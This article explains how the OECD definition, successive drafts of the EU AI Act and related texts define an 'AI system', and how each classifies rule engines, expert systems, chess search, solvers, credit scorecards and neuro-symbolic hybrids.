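# Legal definitions of AI and how they treat rule-based, search-based and hybrid systems

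## What kinds of software are in dispute, and why does the definition matter?

A law's definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which software the law governs. Legislators in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere have written such definitions since 2018, without a settled scientific definition to copy. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, recalls a remark by the computer scientist Oliviero Stock that a hundred AI researchers would give a hundred different definitions.

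Today's best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT, use machine learning, in which people supply data and a fitting procedure, and the fitting produces the program's behaviour. Few people doubt that an AI law should cover these products. The dispute is about software whose logic was written by hand. This includes expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. They drove the AI boom of the late 1970s and the 1980s, and industry still uses programs of this kind. Other disputed programs search through possible moves, solve sets of logical conditions or check proofs. Hybrid systems, which researchers also call neuro-symbolic, combine such methods with machine learning.

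### Being AI and having duties

A law's material scope is the range of things it regulates. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes the provision that applies a law to "AI" from the provision that defines "AI". A program that doesn't meet the definition is excluded before any authority considers how much harm it could do.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to a system only if it meets the Act's definition of an "AI system", the legal term for the whole product, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks behind chatbots. Companies can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and up to 3% for breaching the high-risk and transparency rules, according to *The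 Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report.

Most AI systems face little risk of those fines. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and requires some providers to be open with the public, such as by making clear that a chatbot is a machine. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples of applications with minimal rules or none.

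Article 4 of the EU AI Act obliges every provider and professional user of an AI system to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened that duty in July 2026, so that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. It also postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

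It is uncertain how many systems will face heavy duties. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that, of 559 German AI startups, 25.4% had a high-risk use, another 26.3% had transparency duties, and 48.3% had neither. But the institute classified each company by its riskiest use, and the 628 companies in its full sample had 2,451 uses. The share of high-risk applications is probably lower than the share of high-risk companies, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

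### Six test systems and how they work

In machine learning, a programmer writes a training procedure instead of the final rule. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples. To build a spam filter, people label a pile of emails as spam or not spam, and the procedure finds the parameters that best separate the two. Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of a text, and other programs learn by trial and error from a reward signal. The resulting rule can be hard to read. Trincado Castán notes that a spam filter may give weight to ordinary words like "will" or "visit" for no evident reason.

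Symbolic systems work on explicit symbols, facts and rules. People can usually trace how such a system reached an answer, but someone must first put the subject into rules, which is not feasible for a task like recognising objects in photographs. Six test systems range from plain rules to hybrids.

A **benefits rule engine** calculates entitlements. One of its rules might grant a supplement if the applicant is over 66 and has a weekly income below €200. To apply this rule, the program only compares two numbers in the applicant's file with two numbers in the rule.

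A **medical expert system** keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. Suppose it has two rules: if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis; if a patient has suspected meningitis and bacteria in the spinal fluid, diagnose bacterial meningitis. Given all three findings, the engine applies the first rule, adds "suspected meningitis" to its facts, and then applies the second. This chaining lets it reach the diagnosis even though no single rule links the three findings directly to it. MYCIN, a 1972 system that diagnosed patients from blood tests, was at least as accurate as human doctors, according to Trincado Castán. Expert systems and benefits engines are less distinct than their names suggest, since a benefits code with hundreds of interlocking conditions also chains its rules.

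A **minimax chess program** chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies. Say White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions from White's side, perhaps by counting a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5, and gets +3 and −5 after A, and +1 and 0 after B. Minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Move A is therefore worth min(3, −5) = −5 and move B is worth min(1, 0) = 0, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the best of the four positions. Real programs apply the same arithmetic many moves further ahead. The European Commission observes that such a program can assess positions without prior learning from data. Many newer engines score positions with a trained network, but the test system uses the hand-written count.

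A **solver** finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, or shows that none exist. To check whether b follows from "a or b" and "not a", for example, it adds the condition "not b" and looks for true or false values that satisfy all three. None exist, because a and b would both have to be false, which contradicts "a or b", so b follows. On larger problems, the solver tries a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that solvers of this type can reason over millions of variables, which no human can.

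A **proof checker**, which is grouped with the solver among the six, has a simpler job. It confirms that every step of a proof supplied by someone else follows from permitted rules of logic. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. Engineers use solvers and proof checkers for formal verification, which means proving by computer that a program, design or mathematical argument meets an exact specification.

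A **credit scorecard** is a table of points. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, introduced a new one in March 2026 that adds up points for twelve criteria to give a score between 100 and 999. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a person with no payment problems on record gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a problem gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

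Anyone can do that sum by hand, but the points in a scorecard normally come from data. A common method, logistic regression, estimates a borrower's probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a fact about the borrower, and each w is a weight that the procedure picks so that the estimates fit the record of who defaulted in the past. Because z is a plain sum, a lender can rescale the weights, round them and print them as points. In a general account of its methods, SCHUFA names logistic regression and gradient tree boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and describes both as learning from examples. Yet the company's head said before the launch that the new score would not use complex AI models, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. Both statements can be true, because a person reading a scorecard sees a fixed list of rules,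 even though its builder produced it by fitting a statistical model.

The **language model with a proof checker** is the hybrid. The model proposes a step, and the checker either accepts it or rejects it and makes the model try again. For example, the checker accepts "from *a or b* and *not a*, conclude *b*". It rejects "from *a or b* and *a*, conclude *not b*", because "or" in logic allows both to be true. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof and agents built around Lean as prominent examples. *SPL* (2026) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for olympiad geometry that alternates between a language model and a symbolic deduction engine.

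Combining symbolic and learned methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes symbolic methods as brittle when information is incomplete, and learned ones as often lacking explicit reasoning. Hybrids take many other forms; *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, counts any integration of neural networks with solvers, logical rules or descriptions of how actions change a situation. Two complications matter for lawyers. First, developers also use solvers and proof checkers to provide feedback during training, so symbolic methods can do much to shape a product that contains none when it ships. Second, a checker guarantees only that the output meets the formal specification, so even a valid proof is useless if the specification is wrong.

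| Test system | Who wrote the rules? | Did data shape them? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule engine | Legislators set the conditions and programmers coded them | No |
| Medical expert system | Doctors supplied the rules; engineers encoded them and wrote the engine | No, apart from the doctors' own experience |
| Minimax chess program | Programmers wrote the search and the scoring | No |
| Solver or proof checker | Programmers wrote the procedure; the user supplies the conditions or the proof | No |
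| Credit scorecard | Statisticians chose the criteria; a fitting procedure set the points | Yes, through past repayment records |
| Language model with proof checker | Training set the model's parameters; people wrote the checker | Yes for the model, no for the checker |

People wrote every line of the chess program and the solver, but nobody specified in advance which move or solution they would produce. A definition based on who made the rules can therefore classify these programs differently from one based on where the output came from.

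### Five ways to define the subject

The most concrete approach is to list techniques. The EU's 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with any of the methods listed in an annex. Schuett rates such definitions as precise and practicable, since developers know which technique they used. But the technique is a poor indicator of risk. Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) can train a harmless game-player or a risky robot, and a long list covers much software that needs no regulation. No one knows which techniques will still be in use in twenty years.

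A law can instead describe what the system does. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans set. The EU's final text adds the verb "infers", whose meaning is contested. A functional definition still applies when techniques change, but Schuett objects that it covers far too much, because many ordinary programs turn inputs into outputs that affect something.

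Comparison with human intelligence is the oldest idea of the five. Section 238(g) of a US defence act for fiscal year 2019 defines AI to include systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2019 study by Krafft and others, which found that policymakers lean towards such comparisons while AI researchers prefer to describe technical function. Human intelligence has no agreed definition either, and people stop saying that a task such as calculating a pension takes intelligence once a program does it. John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

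Some laws regulate software according to its effect on people rather than how it works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, has a provision on decisions that computers make without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Schuett contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of birthdays with one that can buy things, and the two differ in risk because of what each can do. This approach suits software of any design, since a badly coded benefits rule can hurt a claimant as much as a faulty neural network can. It is less useful when the harm does not come from a decision about a particular person.

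The newest approach measures computing power or capability. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) called computing thresholds the most popular way to set the scope of rules for frontier AI (the most advanced general models). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10²⁶. Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, a "first approximation" in the words of *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The European Commission may change the threshold or add capability tests. Because the EU figure counts operations in training, a hand-written program has none to count, however much computing it does when it runs.

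Statutes mix these approaches. Section 238(g) offers five alternative tests, including learning from data, performing human-like tasks and acting rationally. Schuett would drop "AI" from scope provisions and combine narrower elements instead. A law could, for example, cover police use of facial recognition based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Some scholars would rather let courts work out the meaning of "AI" case by case, which in Schuett's view passes the problem to judges without solving it. Legislators have mostly kept the word. Sun and colleagues traced the definitions in regulations and technical standards to their sources and found that most led to the OECD.

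## What does the OECD definition say about rules and encoded knowledge?

The OECD began work on a definition in 2018 with more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that they defined an "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. The OECD Council adopted the definition on 22 May 2019 in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of non-binding principles. On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced it with a version that differs in five places, and it kept the new definition when it revised the rest of the text in May 2024.

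| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | It "can" make its outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
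| Variation between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

### What each change did for symbolic systems

The OECD explained its changes in a 2023 post, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. The change to the wording on objectives matters most for rule-based systems. Some programs contain their objective in the code, as the minimax chess program does in its scoring of positions, but many rule-based programs don't. A driving system may have a rule to stop at a red light without any mention in the software of the rule's goal, which is to avoid accidents. The OECD now calls this an implicit objective. The benefits rule engine has one too, since it contains no statement of why a benefit exists. The 2019 text probably covered such programs, because a human had set the aim, but the new wording removes the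 argument that a program without a stated goal has no objective. The OECD also had language models in mind, which acquire objectives from the text and human feedback that developers train them on.

The word "infers" is the change most open to dispute. In the 2023 post, the OECD wrote that a system infers how to generate outputs when it receives input and processes it through models and algorithms to compute an output. Its example was a neural network that classifies the object in an image from the pixels. But the OECD also counted rules as inputs, whether humans or machines provide them. In this sense, the medical expert system infers every time its engine applies a rule to a patient's findings.

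In its explanatory memorandum of March 2024, the OECD added a second sense of "infer", saying the term should be understood as "also referring to the build phase", in which a model "is derived from inputs/data". This makes it unclear whether the definition covers software written entirely by hand, because the programmer, not the machine, worked out how to get from input to output. Such software fails the test if a system must infer in the build phase, but passes if the build phase is only an additional place where inference can happen. Although the word "also" is a weak basis for a legal boundary, the second reading fits the rest of the memorandum better, because the OECD counts as input the "knowledge, rules, and code that humans put into the system during development".

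The other edits barely changed how the definition treats symbolic systems. The OECD considers "content" technically a subset of the three older outputs, and added the word to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. It replaced "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment is also real, in that it accepts actions and returns signals. A chess program that moves pieces on a screen influences an environment under either wording.

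The OECD definition states that AI systems vary in adaptiveness and sets no minimum, so a program that never changes can still be an AI system. Adaptiveness usually concerns machine learning, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice, whereas hand-written rules stay the same until a person edits them. Adaptiveness matters more to regulators than to the definition's scope, because it can invalidate safety assurances given at launch.

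### Models that people build by hand

The OECD (2024) set out the technical background in its full *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system*. According to the memorandum, developers typically build an AI system by combining one or more models, "developed manually or automatically". A symbolic system about manufacturing, for example, might have variables for factories, goods, workers and vehicles, with explicit descriptions of how they relate. The post *What is AI?* quotes the memorandum at length, with a disclaimer that the post's own comments are not necessarily official OECD views.

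People can write those descriptions, or an algorithm can learn them. Decision-tree learning, for example, uses data to produce a tree of logical conditions that an expert might also have written. Inductive logic programming learns logical rules in a similar way. Two lenders could therefore have the same list of conditions, one written by a committee and the other learned by an algorithm, and the OECD's account of models would include both. The OECD has taken this position from the start. Its expert group wrote in a 2019 document, quoted by Sun and colleagues, that a model can be based on "data and/or expert knowledge".

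The OECD treats the knowledge engineer, the person who encodes the experts' knowledge, as the source of part of a hand-built system's intelligence, but adds that the system may contribute complex reasoning of its own. It therefore accepts only part of the objection that such systems are not AI because they only return what their programmers put in. It gives the examples of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a later chess program that learned by playing against itself. Engineers gave both programs the rules of chess, which are enough to make legal moves but not to choose good ones. Deep Blue found its good moves largely by working through how the game might continue.

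The OECD says "there is no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features, and it does not list software that falls outside its definition. Many people no longer consider optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, to be AI, although it uses textbook AI methods. The definition does not exclude a system for being simple. The OECD notes that a simple system can still carry risk, although it may be easier to show that it is safe.

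The OECD deliberately left aside liability and the choice of what to regulate. It expects that governments may need "additional criteria" to narrow the definition for a particular context, and mentions decisions about public benefits as a context that may raise greater concern. Governments that copy the definition into a statute do need such criteria. Sun and colleagues quote the memorandum as including "various kinds of input-output functions" among AI models. If inferring means passing input through a model, and a model can be any such function, ordinary payroll software is hard to exclude. Schuett's complaint that functional definitions cover too much applies fully here. Such breadth is a small problem for voluntary principles but a much larger one for a law with fines.

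### The six test systems under the 2023 text

The OECD's own examples settle most of the cases.

| Test system | AI system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule engine | Probably | Its rules carry an implicit objective and its output is a decision, but it may do too little to "infer" |
| Medical expert system | Yes | The OECD includes knowledge-based approaches, and the engine derives a diagnosis from rules and findings |
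| Minimax chess program | Yes | The OECD lists game-playing systems and discusses Deep Blue |
| Solver or proof checker | Solver yes, checker unclear | The OECD lists "combinatorial problem-solving systems"; it has no similar example for checkers |
| Credit scorecard | Yes | A fitting procedure derived the points from data, and the score is a prediction |
| Language model with proof checker | Yes | The language model meets the definition on its own |

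The benefits engine is the hardest system to classify. Comparing an applicant's age with 66 requires very little inference, but the OECD sets no minimum, and larger engines chain their rules as expert systems do. Anyone who wants to exclude the small engine and include the large one has to choose how many rules separate them, because the OECD doesn't specify a number.

A proof checker also applies rules to its input, and its verdict is arguably a decision. But a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, checks code against formal rules in a similar way, and hardly anyone calls compilers AI. If proof checkers count as AI on these grounds, compilers probably do too.

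In the 2019 document, the OECD expert group described an AI system as having sensors, "operational logic" and actuators, the parts that act on the world. Sun and colleagues point out that a credit-scoring program has no actuator of its own, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. The expert group's diagram allowed humans to serve as sensors and actuators, which made the bank's staff part of the AI system. The 2023 definition avoids this odd result because it only requires outputs that "can influence" an environment, and a score on a loan officer's screen can influence the lending decision.

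### How the wording spread

Sun and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of the OECD's influence. They searched three databases for academic papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and included 37. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, published up to October 2025, and traced which definitions cited or borrowed from which.

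The OECD definitions derive from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and most of the other definitions derive from the OECD's. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings, represents them, reasons and acts, a description that fits logic-based programs as well as learned ones. NIST, the US standards agency, stated in 2023 that it had adapted its definition from the OECD's. A US statute resembles the 2019 OECD text, and the EU adopted most of the 2023 wording in its AI Act. The EU also influenced the OECD, which timed its revision partly to align with the EU's negotiations. The government documents in the review came mainly from the EU, the United States and China, so the finding that most definitions derive from the OECD's applies to those places and the international bodies, and less to the rest of the world.

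Sun and colleagues also argue that the OECD's revisions added to the ambiguity, citing the changing use of the word "model" as evidence. In 2019, a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022, the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". The 2024 memorandum used the term in five ways, including a representation of the world, a component that makes inferences and any function from inputs to outputs. These meanings can conflict, because a planning program uses its model to predict the result of each action before selecting one, whereas in some systems that learn from rewards, the model itself selects the action.

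The criticism is well documented, but it concerns the boundary between a model and the system around it. It doesn't show that the OECD became less clear about rules. The 2019 and 2024 documents both say that people may build a model by hand. The doubt that matters for symbolic systems comes from the verb "infers".

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines inference more firmly, as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and a note lists facts, rules, models and raw data as possible premises. It defines an expert system as an AI system that uses knowledge from human experts "to infer solutions to problems", so the medical expert system is clearly AI under these terms. The standard's general definition of an AI system is looser still. It requires an engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined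 objectives and does not mention inference. A companion report, *Overview of computational approaches for AI systems*, places deductive logic and search techniques alongside neural networks. Standards have no legal force by themselves, so a court could treat this vocabulary as evidence of technical usage and still read a statute differently.

The OECD still uses its 2023 definition. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, repeats the definition and refers companies to the memorandum for the reasoning. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published the same month, maps the features of AI agents (systems that pursue goals and act with some autonomy) onto the existing definition instead of proposing a new one. According to the due diligence guidance, the EU, NIST, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Council of Europe all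 adopt the definition, refer to it or deviate from it only slightly.

Definitions based on the OECD's can differ from it much more in meaning than in wording, as the Council of Europe's treaty on AI shows. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024 after negotiations that included the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty takes its definition from the OECD's 2023 text, but its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". The OECD's explanations contain no such contrast.

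The benefits rule engine seems to be excluded, since people defined all its rules. The expert system and the chess program are harder to classify. People wrote all their rules too, but "simpler" is a poor description of software that chains medical findings or searches millions of positions. Excluding the benefits engine is awkward for a human rights treaty, because the same report lists the distribution of social welfare benefits among the uses that could harm people's rights. A claimant wrongly refused benefits by a hand-coded program may have less protection under the treaty than one refused by a trained model.

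The contrast carries limited weight because the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty and refers readers to the OECD memorandum for the details of the definition. Countries that join the treaty may specify the definition further in their own law but may not limit its scope. A government that wanted to exempt all hand-written software would therefore have to argue that the treaty never covered it. The Council of Europe's later handbook chapter, *AI Systems*, does not resolve the tension. It repeats the contrast with simpler rule-based software and then, a few paragraphs later, adopts the OECD's view that an AI system's input can consist of human-written rules and code.

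## How did the EU's definition change between 2018 and 2024?

The EU first described AI as a research field, then defined it by a list of techniques, and finally adopted wording close to the OECD's. Symbolic systems became less prominent with these changes. The 2021 list named expert systems, but the final Act mentions "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding on its own. The same recital excludes systems whose rules come solely from people.

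### The expert group's description, 2018–2019

In April 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, described AI as systems that show "intelligent behaviour" by analysing their surroundings and acting with some autonomy towards particular goals. In December its outside advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, expanded this description in *A definition of AI* (2018). The group defined an AI system as one that pursues a "complex goal" by perceiving its environment, interpreting data, reasoning about it and deciding on the best action. It divided the field into machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics, and put planning, knowledge representation, search and optimisation under machine reasoning. A system that never adapted its behaviour still counted as "a very basic version" of AI.

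The medical expert system, the chess program and the solver all fit this description. It is doubtful that the benefits rule engine does, because comparing an age and an income with two fixed numbers does not seem to count as pursuing a complex goal. The group's revised version, published in April 2019, added that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model".

This definition was not legally binding. The experts wrote it for their own ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and called it "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art". Several governments still proposed it as law two years later.

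### The Commission's list of techniques, April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Under its Article 3(1), an AI system was software that developers had built with at least one technique from a list, Annex I. The software also had to be able to generate outputs, for objectives that humans had set, that influence its environment. The examples of outputs were "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". As Boone (2023) points out in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, the words "such as" before these examples meant that any other output might count too. The requirement about outputs therefore excluded very little, and the annex had to do most of the work. It had three groups:

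- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, symbolic reasoning and engines that draw deductions from a knowledge base;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises a probability as data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

This draft covered symbolic systems more securely than any later one. Group (b) named expert systems, minimax fell under group (c) as a search method, and a solver fit either group. The credit scorecard also fell under group (c), since logistic regression is a statistical approach. Even the benefits engine probably qualified, because group (b) set no minimum complexity for the logic.

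Article 4 allowed the Commission to update the annex by delegated act, which does not require a new law, as long as any new technique resembled those already listed. According to Boone, this power would have kept the law current, but it would also have let the Commission change who had to comply without a full legislative debate.

Five days before the official proposal, a post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021), quoted the definition. It said the Commission meant to "cast a wide net" and predicted "close scrutiny and possible amendment" of the wording.

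### Objections from companies, campaigners and governments

The Commission invited public comments, and Trincado Castán sorts the responses on the definition into two camps. Intel, IBM and the trade associations DIGITALEUROPE and Developers Alliance thought the definition covered too much. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Alliance for Internet of Things Innovation thought it covered too little. AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to focus on automated decision-making, whatever the technique. The Governance in AI Research Group defended the inclusion of knowledge-based systems. It argued that these systems can mislead people because they explain their answers well, so a user accepts a wrong answer that comes with a plausible reason. Companies had money at stake, with estimates of compliance costs running from about €5,000 to €400,000, although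 researchers dispute how precise those figures are.

The governments' objections mattered more because the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states amend and approve laws, had to agree to the text. The best record of them is the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments from 17 governments. The published version has deletions, so it doesn't show every position, but in most of the legible comments on the definition, governments objected to its breadth. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, France, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden all wrote that it was or might be too broad. Austria complained that it would classify "almost any modern software code" as AI.

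Portugal called the proposal's definition of AI "absurdly vague" because of a logical flaw. The title of Annex I, "Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches", could not limit "logic-based approaches" to those used in AI, because the proposal defined AI as anything that used the techniques in the annex.

Other governments objected to group (c). Slovakia doubted that any "true AI system" relied on those methods alone and asked for a practical example. A minimax chess program is an obvious one, but it would persuade only someone who already accepts that such programs are AI. Belgium warned that randomised medical trials would count as statistical approaches. This objection is weaker, because the proposal covered only software, which a trial is not.

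Several objections concerned hand-written rules directly:

- France suggested that legislators could delete group (b) entirely, or at least for products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
- Estonia wanted to cover only the more complicated uses of machine learning.
- Denmark asked for a recital stating that the automation of "codified rules" is not AI.
- Czechia wanted to exclude "simple" systems with "defined and unchanging algorithms that are determined by humans".

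Sweden used almost the same words as Czechia when it complained about the effect on police systems. Czechia was not entirely consistent, because it also proposed adopting the expert group's 2019 definition, under which an AI system can use symbolic rules.

These governments would be subject to the law themselves, and in warning about excessive burdens they were partly defending their own software. Finland noted that its public sector already used rule-based methods for various tasks. Belgium worried about search tools in law enforcement and about its immigration office. Interior and justice officials had held a workshop on the proposal in September 2021, and the definition was one of its main topics. In a supplement, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland raised the more general fear that the definition "could capture ordinary automated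 processes" and hamper innovation.

Spain wanted to add a fourth group of techniques to the annex, covering game theory, negotiation and argumentation, but also to require that outputs address "ambiguity", to exclude ordinary automation. Slovakia wanted to require that the finished product contain a listed technique, even if one had been used in its development. Under that rule, using a solver only to check a product's training would not have made the product AI.

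Denmark and Czechia also objected to putting the definition in an annex. The EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law by delegated act. Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether the definition of AI could count as non-essential.

### The Council's narrower text, 2021–2022

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in late 2021, wrote the first compromise. It explained the change in a progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). An AI system would have to be capable of determining how to achieve its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Slovenia said this was meant to exclude "more traditional software systems that are normally not considered as artificial intelligence".

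The benefits engine probably fails this test, because legislators and programmers worked out in advance how to get from an application to a decision, while the chess program probably passes because it has to find its own move. Slovenia included "reasoning", so symbolic systems could still qualify, which Estonia's suggestion would have prevented. Slovenia also kept a refined version of Annex I and proposed that the Commission report every 24 months on whether the list needed changes.

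The full compromise, which the Council of the EU (2021) circulated a week later under the same title, introduced the verb "infer", which now dominates the debate. Its recital 6 describes AI systems as able "to infer the way to achieve" their objectives. The OECD borrowed the verb for its own definition two years later. Recital 6 also takes the phrase "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" from an OECD text that Portugal had copied into its comments.

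France took over the presidency in January 2022, and officials discussed the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January, according to the Council of the EU (2022). Czechia followed in July, and its presidency produced the Council's negotiating position, known as the general approach. The text is dated 25 November 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the institutions' texts, dates it to December, when ministers approved it.

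The general approach deleted Annex I and moved two of its three groups into Article 3(1). An AI system now had to operate "with elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". The objectives no longer had to be human-defined. Reports at the time, such as SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, presented the new definition as narrower, and Boone calls it substantially narrower.

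Trincado Castán is more sceptical, and his reading is more careful. Group (c) disappeared from the article, but two new recitals explaining the remaining groups mentioned logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. The credit scorecard and the chess program could therefore still be covered, though this now depended on the recitals.

The bigger change for symbolic systems was a sentence in another recital, under which a system should not count as AI if it uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This gave Denmark and Czechia most of what they had asked for and clearly excluded the benefits engine. It also created a contradiction, because expert systems remained among the listed approaches even though people write all the rules of a typical expert system.

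One can reconcile the two passages by stressing the words "automatically execute operations". A benefits engine carries out steps that someone specified, while an inference engine chains rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. Boone similarly reads the exclusion as aimed at the "mechanical execution of operations". But this distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a large benefits engine also chains its rules.

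### Parliament's position, 2022–2023

The narrowest proposal was a March 2022 draft opinion of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. It limited the definition to machine learning and "optimization approaches", which left out logic-based systems. According to Trincado Castán, the argument for this limit was that learned systems cause the real problems of opacity and unpredictability. The draft would have excluded the expert system as well as the benefits engine. It would have covered the chess program only if choosing the best-scoring move counted as optimisation.

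On 14 June 2023, Parliament instead adopted a definition covering a "machine-based system" that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and can, for "explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs influencing "physical or virtual environments". It doesn't list techniques or require the system to infer anything. Parliament said it wanted to align the Act with the work of international organisations, which would give legal certainty and win wide acceptance.

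As written, Parliament's definition was at least as broad as the Commission's proposal, because it dropped even the loose limit set by Annex I. A recital said that the definition should rest on key characteristics such as "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", but Parliament put none of these in the article. Autonomy was the only criterion that could exclude ordinary software, and the recital described it as some independence from human control, which a benefits engine has if it issues decisions without a clerk.

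Parliament also removed "content" from the listed outputs half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The change had little effect, because a recital classed content as a kind of prediction. Negotiators later put the word back. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) compared the three institutions' drafts and concluded that a definition that lists "content" as an output already covers generative AI.

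Parliament's text aligns with the OECD's 2019 definition only in part, although Trincado Castán describes it as an alignment with that definition. Its phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" are absent from the 2019 definition and match the version that the OECD adopted five months after Parliament's text. The published texts don't show whether Parliament influenced the OECD or knew of wording that the OECD was already considering.

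### Which words survived

Negotiators for the Commission, the Council and Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The final Article 3(1) closely follows the new OECD wording. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit.

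| Wording | First EU draft to use it | Place in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| "infer" | Slovenian compromise, 2021 (recital) | Article 3(1) |
| "machine-based system" | Parliament, 2023, after the OECD's 2019 text | Article 3(1) |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Parliament, 2023 | Article 3(1) |
| "content" as an output | Commission, 2021 | Article 3(1) |
| "learning, reasoning or modelling" | Slovenian compromise, 2021 | Recital 12 |
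| "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" | Commission, 2021 (Annex I) | Recital 12 |
| Exclusion of rules "defined solely by natural persons" | Council, 2022 (recital) | Recital 12 |
| Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation | Commission, 2021 (Annex I) | None |
| "human-defined objectives" | Commission, 2021 | None |

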